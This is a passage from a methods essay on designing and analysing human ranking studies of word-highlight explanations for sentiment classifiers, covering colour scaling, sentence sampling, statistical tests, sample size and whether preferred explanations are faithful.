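The best evidence on how many words to show from full reviews comes from Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* They built a classifier that first selects a set share of the words and then predicts the sentiment from those words alone. Mechanical Turk workers saw the selected words from 100 film reviews, with dots in place of the rest, and guessed the sentiment of the full review. The selected words made up 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50% of the text. For comparison, other workers saw the same amount of randomly selected text. No worker saw the same review twice, so nobody could piece it together from several versions.

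When workers saw 10% of the text, they were right 61% of the time with the classifier's words and 63% with random ones. The classifier's words were more useful than random ones at the longer lengths, and the benefit of adding more words levelled off at around 40%.

Shen and colleagues conclude that the shortest explanations are not the best for human understanding. Their data support this but don't show that the shortest selections were worse than random words. The gap between the two is only two percentage points, and the reported significance test compares which labels workers chose, not how often they were right. In a normal highlighting display, readers can also see the uncoloured words, so they need fewer highlights to follow the text.

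A colouring rule that works for sentences can fail on reviews. Highlighting 20% of the words colours four words in a 20-word sentence, which a reader can compare at a glance, but 100 words in a 500-word review. Reviews also contain plot summaries and changes of opinion, so annotators have to decide which passages matter before they can judge the highlights. A method may win on single sentences because it picks out the one strong adjective, which matters less in a review with thirty. Researchers who want to make claims about reviews should test reviews, perhaps by asking annotators to compare two methods at a time instead of three.

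### From scores to intensity

A program that draws highlights has to convert scores of any size into intensities from 0 (white) to 1 (full colour). Suppose two methods score the same three words, and the program divides the scores either by each method's own maximum or by the larger of the two maximums:

| Method | Scores | Intensity, own maximum | Intensity, shared scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.00, 0.50, 0.25 | 1.00, 0.50, 0.25 |
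| Second | 0.08, 0.04, 0.02 | 1.00, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.025 |

When the program divides each method's scores by that method's own maximum, the two versions look identical and annotators can only guess. On a shared scale, the second method's sentence looks almost blank. Annotators may see the faint colours as even weaker than they are, since some workers in the study by Schuff and colleagues treated a very light highlight as no highlight.

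A shared colour scale makes sense only if the scores have the same units. Integrated gradients and DIG scores do when both methods use the same baseline and explain the same output, because both sets of scores then add up to the same total. The size of LIME's scores depends partly on its settings, so annotators would learn very little about the classifier from seeing a pale LIME version next to a bright integrated gradients version. For a ranking study with different families of method, it's usually better to divide each method's scores by that method's maximum.

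The drawback is that every sentence then gets one word in full colour, even when no word had much influence. An alternative is to use a single scale for all of a method's sentences. Jacovi and colleagues divided all their SHAP scores by 0.405, the largest in their data, so a score of 0.1 always had an intensity of about 0.25. This lets readers compare sentences, but one extreme score can make everything else pale. Kamp and colleagues point out that individual scores tend to be smaller in longer sentences, so the words in those sentences also tend to look paler.

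Scaling doesn't remove differences in how methods spread their scores across words. For example, (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) both add up to 1. Dividing each set by its maximum gives about (1.00, 0.06, 0.06) and (1.00, 0.75, 0.75), so readers would see one bright word in the first and three in the second.

A simple way to measure this spread is the effective number of highlighted words. If p is each word's share of the total absolute score, then

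$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

This gives 1.2 for the first set of scores and 2.9 for the second. Reporting each method's average would show whether annotators were comparing sparse highlights with dense ones.

### A preference for the look

Some annotators may prefer a single bright word because it gives a clear reason for the label, while others may prefer several coloured words because the explanation seems more thorough. Either preference could decide a ranking regardless of which words the methods picked. The winning method would then rank first because of how its highlights look, and a designer could give any other method the same look by changing its colouring rule.

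To test for this, a researcher can redraw every method's highlights with the same set of intensities, keeping each method's ranking of the words but ignoring the sizes of the scores. In a 20-word sentence, each method's top four words might get intensities of 1.00, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25, with no colour on the rest. A new group of annotators then ranks these versions.

Suppose annotators preferred the first method on 65% of sentences with the original colours and on 52% with matched intensities. Most of its lead would then have come from the colouring. If the figure stayed near 65%, the choice and order of the highlighted words would better explain the preference.

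Matching the intensities also discards information about the classifier. If a classifier relied almost entirely on "wonderful", one bright word shows this more accurately than four graded colours. Researchers should therefore test the redrawn versions alongside the originals and report both results.

A more thorough design for comparing two methods shows each method's words once with its own colour intensities and once with the other's, making four versions of each sentence. If annotators consistently pick the versions with one bright word, whichever method chose that word, their preference is for the colouring. This design doubles the number of versions, so a researcher might use it on only some of the sentences.

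### Signs, special tokens and punctuation

Many methods produce negative scores for words that count against the predicted label. If a display gives these words the same colour as supporting words, "bothersome" could look like a reason for "positive" even though its score was strongly negative. Two colours, such as the red and blue of Sanyal and Ren, avoid this, but readers may take them to mean positive and negative sentiment. When the predicted label is "negative", colouring "bothersome" red means that it supports that label. The legend should therefore read "supports the label" and "counts against the label", and a practice question can check that annotators understood.

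The treatment of negative scores also affects which words count as top-scored. In the invented scores for "First good, then bothersome", "good" had +0.45, "bothersome" −0.20 and "then" +0.03. The top two words are "good" and "bothersome" if the program ranks by absolute size, but "good" and "then" if it ranks by signed score. A study should use one rule for all methods. Some methods never produce negative scores, so annotators could recognise their versions because they would contain only red words. It may then be fairer to show only supporting words for every method.

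BERT-type models add special tokens to each sentence, including a classification token at the start and a separator at the end. These tokens receive scores too, and the examples in Sanyal and Ren's appendix still contain them. Most annotators wouldn't know what they mean, so it's better to hide them, and to do so before scaling the scores. Suppose the classification token has a score of 0.60 and "good" has 0.30. If the program scales the scores before hiding the token, "good" appears at half intensity with no visible reason, whereas hiding the token first gives "good" full colour. The researcher should still report how much of each method's total score fell on hidden tokens.

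Models also split rare words into pieces, so the program has to combine the pieces' scores into one score for the word. Adding them keeps the total unchanged, which suits integrated gradients. Shen and colleagues took the largest score instead. If the pieces score 0.3 and 0.2, adding gives the word 0.5 and taking the largest gives it 0.3, so all methods need the same rule.

Punctuation is harder to deal with, because some methods select it much more often than others. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) reports that roughly 10% of the top four tokens from integrated gradients were punctuation marks, while LIME and SHAP showed no such preference. The classifier was probably not relying on full stops, since nearly every input ended with one. Kamp and colleagues suggest that some methods find the right part of a sentence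 without finding the exact word. In support of this, the methods agreed more when the comparison used whole phrases instead of single tokens.

Coloured full stops will probably lower a method's ranking. Hiding them would make the method look more sensible than it is, so the main study should leave them in. A second version that colours whole phrases could show whether annotators objected to the part of the sentence or only to the exact token. These results come from sentence pairs, and the share of punctuation may differ in film reviews.

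Red and green are a poor choice for marking the words that count for and against the label, because around 8% of men with northern European ancestry have difficulty telling some reds and greens apart. A study with 50 male annotators could easily include four of them. Blue and orange are safer, and underlining the words that count against the label adds a cue that doesn't depend on colour. The researcher can also view the sentences in a colour-blindness simulator and ask annotators whether they could tell the colours apart.

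### Sampling the sentences

A random sample is the simplest choice and represents typical text fairly, but it may contain few of the sentences that matter most. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, it will misclassify about five of 50 random sentences. Shen and colleagues left out all misclassified sentences, as Singh and colleagues had done, so neither study can show how people respond to explanations of wrong predictions.

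It's better to include a planned number of wrong predictions and report the results for them separately. A classifier with 90% accuracy would make about 87 errors on the 872 development sentences of SST-2, which is enough to choose from. Somebody should read each of these sentences first, since the dataset's label may be wrong rather than the prediction.

The researcher can also control how far the methods disagree. Kamp and colleagues measure agreement by taking each method's top k words and calculating, for every word that at least one method selected, the share of methods that selected it. Their score, agreement@k, is the average of these shares. When every method selects exactly k words, it simplifies to

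$$\text{agreement@}k = \frac{k}{\text{number of different words selected by any method}}$$

With three methods and k = 4, the score is 1 if all three select the same four words and 4/12, or about 0.33, if they have no words in common. The measure does not account for intensities or signs, so two versions with perfect agreement can still look different.

A study needs some sentences with low agreement and some with high agreement. Low agreement makes a ranking more sensitive because the highlights differ enough for annotators to choose between them, while the high-agreement sentences show how often the choice of method makes little difference. Agreement also depends on sentence length, so the researcher should separate high from low within each range of lengths. Otherwise, the low-agreement group could consist mostly of long sentences.

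One workable plan is to group the sentences by length (5 to 11, 12 to 18 or 19 to 25 words), by whether the prediction is right or wrong, and by whether agreement is high or low. Picking five random sentences from each of the 12 combinations gives 60 sentences, 30 with right predictions and 30 with wrong ones. That is enough for a rough comparison of right and wrong predictions, but five sentences are too few to draw conclusions about any single combination.

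A sample like this no longer represents ordinary text, so the overall result needs to be weighted by how common each group of sentences is. Suppose the methods disagree strongly on 20% of all sentences, but those sentences make up half the sample. If annotators prefer one method on 70% of them and on 52% of the rest, the unweighted average is 61%, which overstates the preference for that method on ordinary text. The weighted average is 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 52 = 55.6%.

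## Collecting and analysing the rankings

Suppose a researcher has chosen a question, a set of sentences and a colouring rule to compare three explanation methods, A, B and C. How they collect and analyse the rankings can still affect which method ranks first, and it strongly affects how certain that result looks.

### Collecting the rankings

Annotators shouldn't know which method produced which version. Neutral labels are enough if the program reassigns them at random for every sentence. With fixed labels, an annotator who has liked "version 2" several times may start to look for it. Annotators who know the researchers may still recognise a method. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) provides a standard form for describing human evaluations, which includes questions on whether the researchers knew any participants and whether any researchers took part.

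All versions also need the same format, with one row of coloured words per method and punctuation handled the same way. Otherwise, annotators could recognise a method by its format, as they probably could with ACD.

The program should shuffle the positions of the versions. Suppose method A always appears on the left, and 30% of the rankings come from people who click from left to right without reading. If everyone else has no preference, A comes first in 0.30 + 0.70/3 = 53% of the rankings. Three versions can appear in six orders, and the program can use each order equally often. It should record the positions so that the researcher can check whether the left-hand version came first more than a third of the time. The program should also shuffle the order of the sentences, because people can start to use a scale differently during a study.

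Annotators should be able to put two versions in the same place, so that they don't have to guess when they see no difference.

Repeating a few sentences later in the session, with the versions in new positions, shows how consistent each annotator is. If an annotator picks the version they like better with probability q each time, two answers about the same pair match with probability q² + (1 − q)². An annotator whose answers match 70% of the time has a q of about 0.82. Even if such annotators all liked A better than B on every sentence, A would beat B in only about 82% of the rankings. An observed preference of 60% looks stronger when compared with this maximum than with 100%.

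The study should also include random highlights as a control. One way to make them is to shuffle a real method's scores among the words of a sentence, which keeps the intensities but removes the connection to the classifier. Attention checks should be separate questions with an obvious answer, such as an instruction to choose the second version, because excluding annotators as inattentive when they prefer the random highlights would ensure that the real methods beat the control.

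Several annotators should rank the explanations for each sentence. With only one annotator per sentence, the researcher can't tell whether a method came last because it explained the sentence badly or because that annotator has unusual taste.

Finally, the researcher should write an analysis plan before collecting data, naming the main comparison, the treatment of ties, the exclusion rules and the statistical test. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) notes that researchers can mostly fill in the first version of Belz and Thomson's form before a study starts, and Belz and Thomson recommend completing the current version beforehand. Each choice left open until the data are in gives the researcher another chance to find an apparent winner. With three independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 14%.

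### One hundred rankings

Suppose the study produces 100 rankings, with no ties:

| Order, best to worst | Rankings |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 |
| A, C, B | 15 |
| B, A, C | 20 |
| B, C, A | 10 |
| C, A, B | 15 |
| C, B, A | 10 |

The mean ranks of A, B and C are 1.75, 2.00 and 2.25. A beat B in 60 rankings and C in 65, and B beat C in 60.

The usual test for data like these is the Friedman test. It adds up the squared distances of the mean ranks from the value expected by chance, which is 2 for three methods. With n rankings of k methods, where R̄ⱼ is the mean rank of method j,

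$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12n}{k(k+1)} \sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(\bar R_j - \frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2$$

Here the statistic is 100 × (0.0625 + 0 + 0.0625) = 12.5. With three methods, this corresponds to p ≈ 0.002.

That p-value shows only that the methods are unlikely to be equal, though most papers would report it and name A the winner. To find out which ones differ, the researcher has to compare pairs. A simple sign test gives p = 0.004 for A against C, and p = 0.057 for both A against B and B against C. Correcting for three comparisons raises these values to about 0.01 and 0.11. So even if all 100 rankings are independent, the data support only the claim that people prefer A to C.

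The p-value also says little about how much the annotators agreed. Kendall's W measures agreement on a scale from 0, where all the mean ranks are equal, to 1, where every ranking is the same:

$$W = \frac{\chi^2_F}{n(k-1)} = \frac{12.5}{100 \times 2} = 0.0625$$

A W of 0.0625 means there is almost no agreement, and the average correlation between pairs of the 100 rankings is only about 0.05. The result is significant only because there are many rankings. With the same proportions of each order, 25 rankings would give a statistic of 3.1 (p = 0.21) and 400 would give 50, but W would still be 0.0625.

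W can be low because annotators disagree about every sentence, or because the best method changes from one sentence to the next, even if annotators agree perfectly about each one. In the second case, a designer could learn a lot from seeing which sentences suit which method. The researcher can distinguish the two cases by calculating W separately for each sentence, but only if several people ranked the same sentence.

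### Ten people with ten rankings each

The Friedman test treats the 100 rankings as independent. Suppose 10 annotators ranked 10 sentences each. An annotator who likes sparse highlights will probably favour the same method repeatedly, so their tenth ranking adds less information than a new annotator's first.

The design effect gives a rough idea of how much information the study loses. If each annotator provides m rankings and the correlation between rankings by the same annotator is ρ, then

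$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the 100 rankings carry about as much information as 36 independent ones. Dividing the Friedman statistic by 2.8 gives about 4.5, and the p-value rises from 0.002 to about 0.11. The mean ranks and W don't change. The correction is approximate, but it shows that a modest correlation can make a convincing result inconclusive.

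Resampling whole annotators handles the problem more directly. Suppose the ten annotators ranked A above B 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 times out of 10. That is 60 of the 100 rankings, with a correlation of about 0.2 between rankings by the same annotator. A program draws ten annotators at random from this list, allowing repeats, and keeps all ten rankings from each. It calculates how often A beat B, then repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results run from about 45% to 75%. Resampling the 100 rankings one by one, as if each came from a different person, would give a misleadingly narrow range of about 50% to 70%. With only ten annotators, even the wider range is slightly too narrow, and an interval based on the t distribution runs from 42% to 78%.

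The same procedure works for sentences. Drawing annotators shows how much the result might change with other people, and drawing sentences does the same for other text. To generalise to both, a researcher should draw both in each round. Resampling can't make up for having very few sentences. The three sentiment sentences that Singh and colleagues used allow only ten different sets.

A mixed model handles both sources of variation in one equation. For a comparison of A and B, it could be

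$$\log\frac{P(\text{A above B})}{P(\text{B above A})} = \beta + u_{\text{annotator}} + v_{\text{sentence}}$$

Here β is the overall preference for A, u is how far an annotator departs from it, and v is how far a sentence departs from it. The model estimates how much u and v vary and includes this variation in the uncertainty of β.

In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) used such a model for written explanations of two classifiers, one identifying phone customers likely to change provider and the other identifying smokers. Each explanation named the features behind a prediction. For one version, the researchers chose features only for how informative they were. For the other, they also favoured features that people found easy to understand. Sixty people each made five choices per classifier,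 giving 300 choices for each classifier.

In the comparisons about phone customers, participants chose the easier explanation 185 times out of 300. This would be about 4.0 standard errors from an even split if the 300 choices were independent. In the mixed model, it was 3.05 standard errors, which is still significant (p = 0.002). Stable differences between participants accounted for 26% of the variation on the model's underlying scale, so 0.2 is a realistic correlation to assume between choices by the same participant when planning a ranking study. The model's estimated chance of choosing the easier explanation was 64.5%, slightly above the raw 61.7%, because it is for a typical participant rather than an average over all participants.

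### Adding a fourth method

Mean ranks have a further weakness, which more annotators won't fix. Suppose the same annotators also rank a method D, and their preferences among A, B and C stay exactly the same. D beats A in 40 rankings, B in 10 and C in 10. (This is possible. D could come just above A in the 20 rankings that had A last, in 10 of the 20 that went B, A, C and in 10 of the 15 that went C, A, B, and last in the other 60.)

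Every time D beats a method, that method drops one place:

| Method | Mean rank without D | Rankings in which D beat it | Mean rank with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.75 | 40 | 2.15 |
| B | 2.00 | 10 | 2.10 |
| C | 2.25 | 10 | 2.35 |
| D | – | – | 3.40 |

Although D is clearly the worst of the four methods, including it changes the winner by mean rank to B. A still beats B in 60 of the 100 rankings, C in 65 and D in 60, so a majority prefers A to each of the other methods.

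Adding a new method can change the mean ranks of the older ones unevenly if it competes with some more than others. For example, it might pick the same kinds of words as one older method and colour them slightly better on some sentences, which would worsen that method's mean rank more than the others'. Researchers usually choose which older methods to include, so they can influence the mean ranks without intending to. Random highlights also count as one of the methods if annotators rank them along with the real ones. A mean rank is therefore meaningful only alongside a list of the methods that were ranked. Counts of how often each method beat each of the others don't have this problem, provided that adding a new method doesn't change how people see the old ones.

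### Models with one strength per method

Researchers often summarise pairwise results with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each method a strength w. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, describe it as the standard approach for learning from people's choices between two outputs of an AI system. The probability that method i beats method j is

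$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j}$$

The model, fitted to the original 100 rankings, predicts that A beats B 58% of the time (60% observed), A beats C 67% of the time (65% observed) and B beats C 58% of the time (60% observed). One strength each for A, B and C therefore describes the data well.

The Plackett-Luce model extends this to whole rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best of all the versions, then the best of those left. The probability of the order A, B, C is

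$$P(A, B, C) = \frac{w_A}{w_A + w_B + w_C} \times \frac{w_B}{w_B + w_C}$$

In the example, the fitted strengths are about 0.45, 0.33 and 0.22. They predict 27, 18, 22, 11, 13 and 9 rankings for the six orders in the first table, close to the actual counts of 30, 15, 20, 10, 15 and 10.

Neither model solves the problem with D. When every pair of methods meets equally often, Bradley-Terry always orders the methods by total wins. With D included, A has 185 wins and B has 190, so B comes first again. Plackett-Luce also puts B first when fitted to the four-method rankings described above. However, comparing a model's predictions with the actual results can reveal the problem. Bradley-Terry predicts that A beats B 49% of the time and that D beats A 19% of the time, but the true figures are 60% and 40%. Errors this large show that a single strength per method can't describe these preferences, and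 the researcher should report the pairwise results instead.

Both models assume that the ratio of two methods' strengths doesn't depend on which other methods are present. This is least plausible when two methods are closely related, like DIG and ordinary integrated gradients. If we add a near-copy of A to the original three methods, Plackett-Luce predicts that B's share of first places will drop from 33% to 22%. But the two copies would probably split A's first places between them, and B's share would stay about the same.

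The basic versions also treat all answers as independent, so a researcher still needs to resample by annotator and sentence or add terms for them.

Annotators can compare all the methods on every sentence if there are only three or four, but with dozens, the choice of pairs starts to matter. In simulations with 100 items, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos found that choosing pairs with uncertain outcomes gave much more accurate results than choosing the same number of pairs at random. Their simulated annotators had no personal tastes, so the improvement may be smaller with real people.

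### When annotators see no difference

If two versions tie for first place in a ranking of three, each usually gets rank 1.5, and the Friedman test has a correction for ties. In pairwise data, a researcher can count a tie as half a win for each side, drop it, or use a Bradley-Terry model with an extra parameter for how often people see no difference.

The choice can affect the result when ties are common. In *Discrete Subgraph Sampling for Interpretable Graph based Visual Question Answering*, Tilli and Vu (2024) studied a model that answers questions about a picture from a graph of the objects in it. Its explanation is the set of objects it used, and the researchers compared three ways of selecting that set (AIMLE, SIMPLE and IMLE). Sixty participants made 18 comparisons each, and 473 of the 1,080 comparisons (44%) were ties.

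Tilli and Vu fitted an extended Bradley-Terry model in which each tie had a weight of 1/6, to emphasise the cases where people had a preference. AIMLE came first with a strength of 0.17, followed by SIMPLE at −0.07 and IMLE at −0.10. They also published the raw counts, which allow a check:

| Method | Preferred | Tied | Not preferred | Score, ties as half wins | Score, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
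| AIMLE | 226 | 339 | 155 | 55% | 59% |
| SIMPLE | 200 | 257 | 263 | 46% | 43% |
| IMLE | 181 | 350 | 189 | 49% | 49% |

AIMLE comes first either way, but IMLE replaces SIMPLE in second place. SIMPLE has more wins than IMLE but many more losses, and it isn't clear why the published model puts SIMPLE ahead. Their estimated strengths are very close, though. If these are on the usual logarithmic scale, SIMPLE would beat IMLE in 50.7% of comparisons that don't end in a tie.

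This affects one of the paper's main conclusions. Tilli and Vu report that two automatic measures put the three methods in the same order as people did, a rank correlation of 1. If IMLE were second, the correlation would be 0.5. Either way, three methods are too few for a rank correlation to show much.

Some researchers rule out ties and ask how strong the preference is. In *HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support conversations, judges must pick a winner and rate the strength of the win on a five-point scale. A very weak win is then much like a tie. But people use such scales differently, so two judges with the same slight preference may give it different ratings. For word highlights, a "no difference" button seems more natural because two versions of a sentence can look identical.

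### Ranking, rating and best-worst scaling

Rossberg and colleagues also had 59 other people rate the same explanations one at a time, using ten questions that gave a total score between 10 and 50. The easier explanations scored 1.03 points higher for the phone-customer classifier (p = 0.17) and 0.08 points higher for the smoker classifier (p = 0.85). Neither difference was significant, although people who chose between the two versions had significantly preferred the easier one for both classifiers.

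Rossberg and colleagues suggest that a direct choice is more sensitive, while their rating scale hadn't been validated and may be noisy. That is probably right, but there's another way to read the figures for smokers. The 95% confidence interval for the ratings extends to an advantage of only about 1 point on a scale with a range of 40. Yet people who saw both versions chose the easier one in 200 of 300 comparisons. These results are compatible if, as may have happened with the robot explanations that Nigro and colleagues tested, people noticed a slight difference only when they saw both versions. A method can therefore win two-thirds of the time with an advantage that hardly anyone would notice in ordinary use. (The two groups also answered different questions, which may explain some of the gap.)

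Ratings can show that annotators found all the methods poor, which a ranking can't. They also allow at least rough comparisons of methods across sessions. Their main drawback is that people have different rating habits. In the ratings for smokers, stable differences between participants accounted for 80% of the variation that the type of explanation didn't explain. A study can remove these differences by having each person rate every method, as Rossberg and colleagues did, but a study that shows each person only one method needs a large sample to compensate for them.

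In best-worst scaling, annotators pick only the best and the worst version. A method's score is the number of times it was picked as best minus the number of times it was picked as worst, divided by the number of times it appeared. With three versions, this is the same task as ranking, because the remaining version must be in the middle. With four, the two picks give the order of five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown, and annotators save some effort.

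Best-worst scores also depend on what else is being ranked. In the example, A, B and C score 0.25, 0.00 and −0.25. Adding D in the positions described earlier changes these scores to 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, and D scores −0.60. A still leads this time, but its lead over B shrinks from 0.25 to 0.05 even though no one has changed how they rank A against B.

For three or four methods on short sentences, a full ranking that allows ties works well. Adding one rating per sentence, such as how convincing the top-ranked explanation is, would show whether the winner is any good. For longer texts or more methods, pairwise comparisons or best-worst scaling are easier for annotators.

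### Choosing the sample size

Small samples are common in research on explanations. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found an average of 34.5 users per study. Among the purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 or fewer participants, and only six acknowledged this as a limitation.

To choose a sample size, the researcher first decides on the smallest preference worth detecting. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of how people understand explanations of credit decisions, took the common approach of assuming a "medium" effect by a standard convention. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, it needed about 53 participants in each of six groups, or 318 in total. It recruited 320 and kept 316 after attention checks. The convention is convenient, but it isn't based on what would matter to a user. In a ranking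 study, it's easier to think in percentages and ask whether anyone would choose method A over method B because people prefer it 55% of the time.

If the true preference for A over B is p, a two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting it with about this many independent rankings:

$$n = \frac{\left(0.98 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{(p - 0.5)^2}$$

By that calculation, detecting a 70% preference takes 47 rankings, a 60% preference takes 194 and a 55% preference takes 783. The study with 100 rankings had only about an even chance of detecting the 60% preference for A over B, even if every ranking came from a different person. Testing all three pairs with a simple correction would raise the number needed for a 60% preference to about 260.

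The next step is to multiply by the design effect. With a correlation of 0.2 between rankings by the same annotator, a preference of 60% requires:

| Rankings per annotator | Design effect | Annotators | Total rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 194 | 194 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 70 | 350 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 55 | 550 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 47 | 940 |
| 50 | 10.8 | 42 | 2,100 |

Collecting more rankings from the same people soon helps very little. Going from 10 to 50 rankings per person reduces the number of annotators needed by only 13 and nearly quadruples the total number of rankings. With fewer than 39 annotators, the study can't reach an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, however many sentences they rank.

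Sentences set a similar limit. If a annotators produce n rankings spread evenly over s sentences, and ρₐ and ρₛ are the correlations between rankings by the same annotator and of the same sentence, the number of independent rankings that would carry the same information is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{\rho_a}{a} + \dfrac{\rho_s}{s} + \dfrac{1 - \rho_a - \rho_s}{n}}$$

If 80 annotators each rank 10 of the 60 sentences in the previous section's sampling plan, they will produce 800 rankings, about 13 per sentence. Assuming a correlation of 0.1 between rankings of the same sentence, the 800 rankings provide as much information as about 198 independent ones, just over the 194 required. *Explanation Navigator* paid participants $6.10 for about 15 minutes. If ten rankings take that long, paying the annotators the same amount would cost about $490 before the recruitment site's fees.

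A pilot with perhaps ten people is worthwhile to measure these correlations, which are otherwise guesses. The researcher can also use the pilot data to simulate several hundred full studies, run the planned analysis on each and count how often it detects the preference. Simulation takes more work than a formula, but it can handle ties, exclusions and unequal numbers of rankings.

### What to report

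Many papers leave out details that readers need. *Better than Random* (2024) looked at 270 papers in which people evaluated only a sample of the test data, and found that up to 39.3% gave no information on how the sample was chosen. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reports that many user studies of explanations omit who the participants were, what procedure they followed or what the researchers measured. The DIG paper, which doesn't give the number of annotators or name a test, is fairly typical.

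Several checklists now cover such studies. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) includes the exact questions, the number of participants, a power analysis, a significance test and an analysis of the quality of the annotations. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds the smallest effect that the study could detect, the handling of multiple comparisons and the assumptions about which observations are independent. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a public analysis plan with its version history, and a separate discussion of statistical and practical significance. For a ranking study of word highlights, a full report would include:

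- the exact question and instructions, with a picture of the screen that annotators saw
- the number of annotators, where they came from, what they earned and whether any of them knew the authors
- the practice questions, attention checks and exclusion rules, and how many people each rule removed
- the number of sentences, how the researcher chose them, their lengths and how many had wrong predictions
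- the settings of each explanation method and the rule for turning scores into colours
- how the program assigned positions, and how often the version in each position came first
- how many sentences each annotator ranked, and how many annotators ranked each sentence
- the number of times annotators gave each possible order, including ties
- a table of how often each method beat, tied with or lost to each other method, including random highlights
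- the mean ranks, with a note on which end of the scale is best
- the agreement between annotators on the same sentence, and each annotator's agreement with their own earlier answers
- the statistical test, what it treated as independent, the treatment of ties, exact p-values and a confidence interval for the main preference
- the reason for the sample size
- the dated analysis plan and any departures from it
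- the individual rankings, with an anonymous code for each annotator and sentence, so that others can rerun the analysis

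## Whether the preferred explanation is the faithful one

Suppose a classifier gives "A charming film with plenty of heart" a probability of 0.95 for positive. One explanation method highlights "charming" and another "film". Deleting "charming" lowers the probability only to 0.90, while deleting "film" lowers it to 0.40, so comprehensiveness is 0.05 for "charming" and 0.55 for "film". Most annotators would probably still prefer the highlight on "charming", since "film" is neither praise nor criticism.

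A classifier could learn to rely on "film" if, for example, reviewers in its training data tended to write "film" when they liked what they saw and "movie" when they didn't. The deletion doesn't prove that this classifier relies on the word, because "A charming with plenty of heart" is ungrammatical, and that may be why the probability dropped. Replacing "film" with "movie" would be a better check. If the probability again falls to about 0.40, the classifier probably relies on "film". If it stays near 0.95, the broken grammar is the more likely cause of the original drop.

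### Words that predict the unexpected sentiment

Real classifiers learn associations like this. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained a separate classifier on Amazon reviews for each of five product categories. They used logistic regression, which gives every word a fixed weight, so it is clear which label a word counts towards. "Problems" counted towards positive, because satisfied customers write things like "no more problems". In reviews of car products, "fit" counted towards negative, because people tend to mention fit only when a part doesn't fit.

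Qu and colleagues then showed each of 300 people four such words. All the words had large weights, and leaving any of them out made the classifier significantly worse. The 50 participants who received no further information named the right sentiment 50% of the time, no better than guessing. In just 25% of cases, they named the right sentiment and also said a classifier should treat the word as strong evidence.

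The researchers chose these words because they were confusing, so the 50% figure doesn't measure how often classifiers rely on unexpected words. Participants also judged the words without the surrounding text. Someone who sees "problems" highlighted in "I've had no more problems" would probably find the word less puzzling.

Other participants saw information about the training reviews. A pie chart showing how many of the reviews containing the word were positive helped people name the right sentiment, but they didn't find it significantly more helpful or trustworthy than having no tool. People who saw the chart with example reviews or common phrases did better on both counts. So a highlight that looks wrong at first can become convincing once people see why the word is informative, but ranking studies normally don't show annotators this information.

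### What annotators can and cannot judge

Annotators who see only a sentence, its label and the highlights have no information about the classifier, and recruiting more or better annotators wouldn't change that. If one classifier relied on "film" and another on "charming", annotators would presumably rank the two highlights the same way for both classifiers, so the ranking could be right for only one.

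We can't assume that models reason as people do. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a BERT model to answer multiple-choice questions about short texts, and it answered 65.7% of them correctly. When they deleted the questions, leaving only the texts and the possible answers, the model still gave the same answer 64.0% of the time, and 68.4% of the time when its original answer had been correct. So even a correct answer is poor evidence that a model used the question. A faithful explanation of many of these answers would give the question very little importance, which most people would presumably find absurd.

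Ju and colleagues accept that human judgement is still informative. Many explanation methods never use human annotations, so any match between their highlights and the words people would pick probably comes from the classifier. When a sentiment classifier mostly relies on words like "charming", faithful highlights will usually be plausible too, and a method that keeps highlighting "of" is probably picking up noise. In that case, preference would be a reasonable guide to faithfulness.

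How well annotators' preferences identify the faithful explanation depends on how often the classifier uses the words people expect. If the classifier does so on 90% of sentences, one of the two explanations is always faithful, and annotators always choose the one with the expected word, they will be right 90% of the time. The other 10% are likely to include many of the sentences a developer most needs explained, such as those where the classifier has learned something strange. Finding the actual percentage also requires testing the classifier.

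Plausibility may also be worth valuing for its own sake. Qu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which users ignored highlights that made no sense to them. If two highlights are equally faithful, the more plausible one is usually the better choice. Someone skimming hundreds of reviews may only want to see evidence for each label, whether or not the classifier used it.

This defence works only if nobody presents the highlights as the classifier's reasons. Sun warns that unfaithful highlights presented this way can give users unjustified confidence in the model and hide its failures. Developers can even make explanations look acceptable while the model relies on other words.

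### DIG's lead on both kinds of score

In the case of DIG, human preference and automatic scores seem to agree. Sanyal and Ren calculated the automatic scores on the full SST-2 test set and on 2,000 random reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. The table shows the results for the two classifiers in their human study, using the DIG variant with the better log-odds score on each dataset:

| Dataset and classifier | Measure | DIG | Integrated gradients | GradientSHAP |
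|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, DistilBERT | Log-odds (lower is better) | −1.259 | −0.950 | −0.778 |
| SST-2, DistilBERT | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.307 | 0.248 | 0.216 |
| SST-2, DistilBERT | Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.241 | 0.275 | 0.308 |
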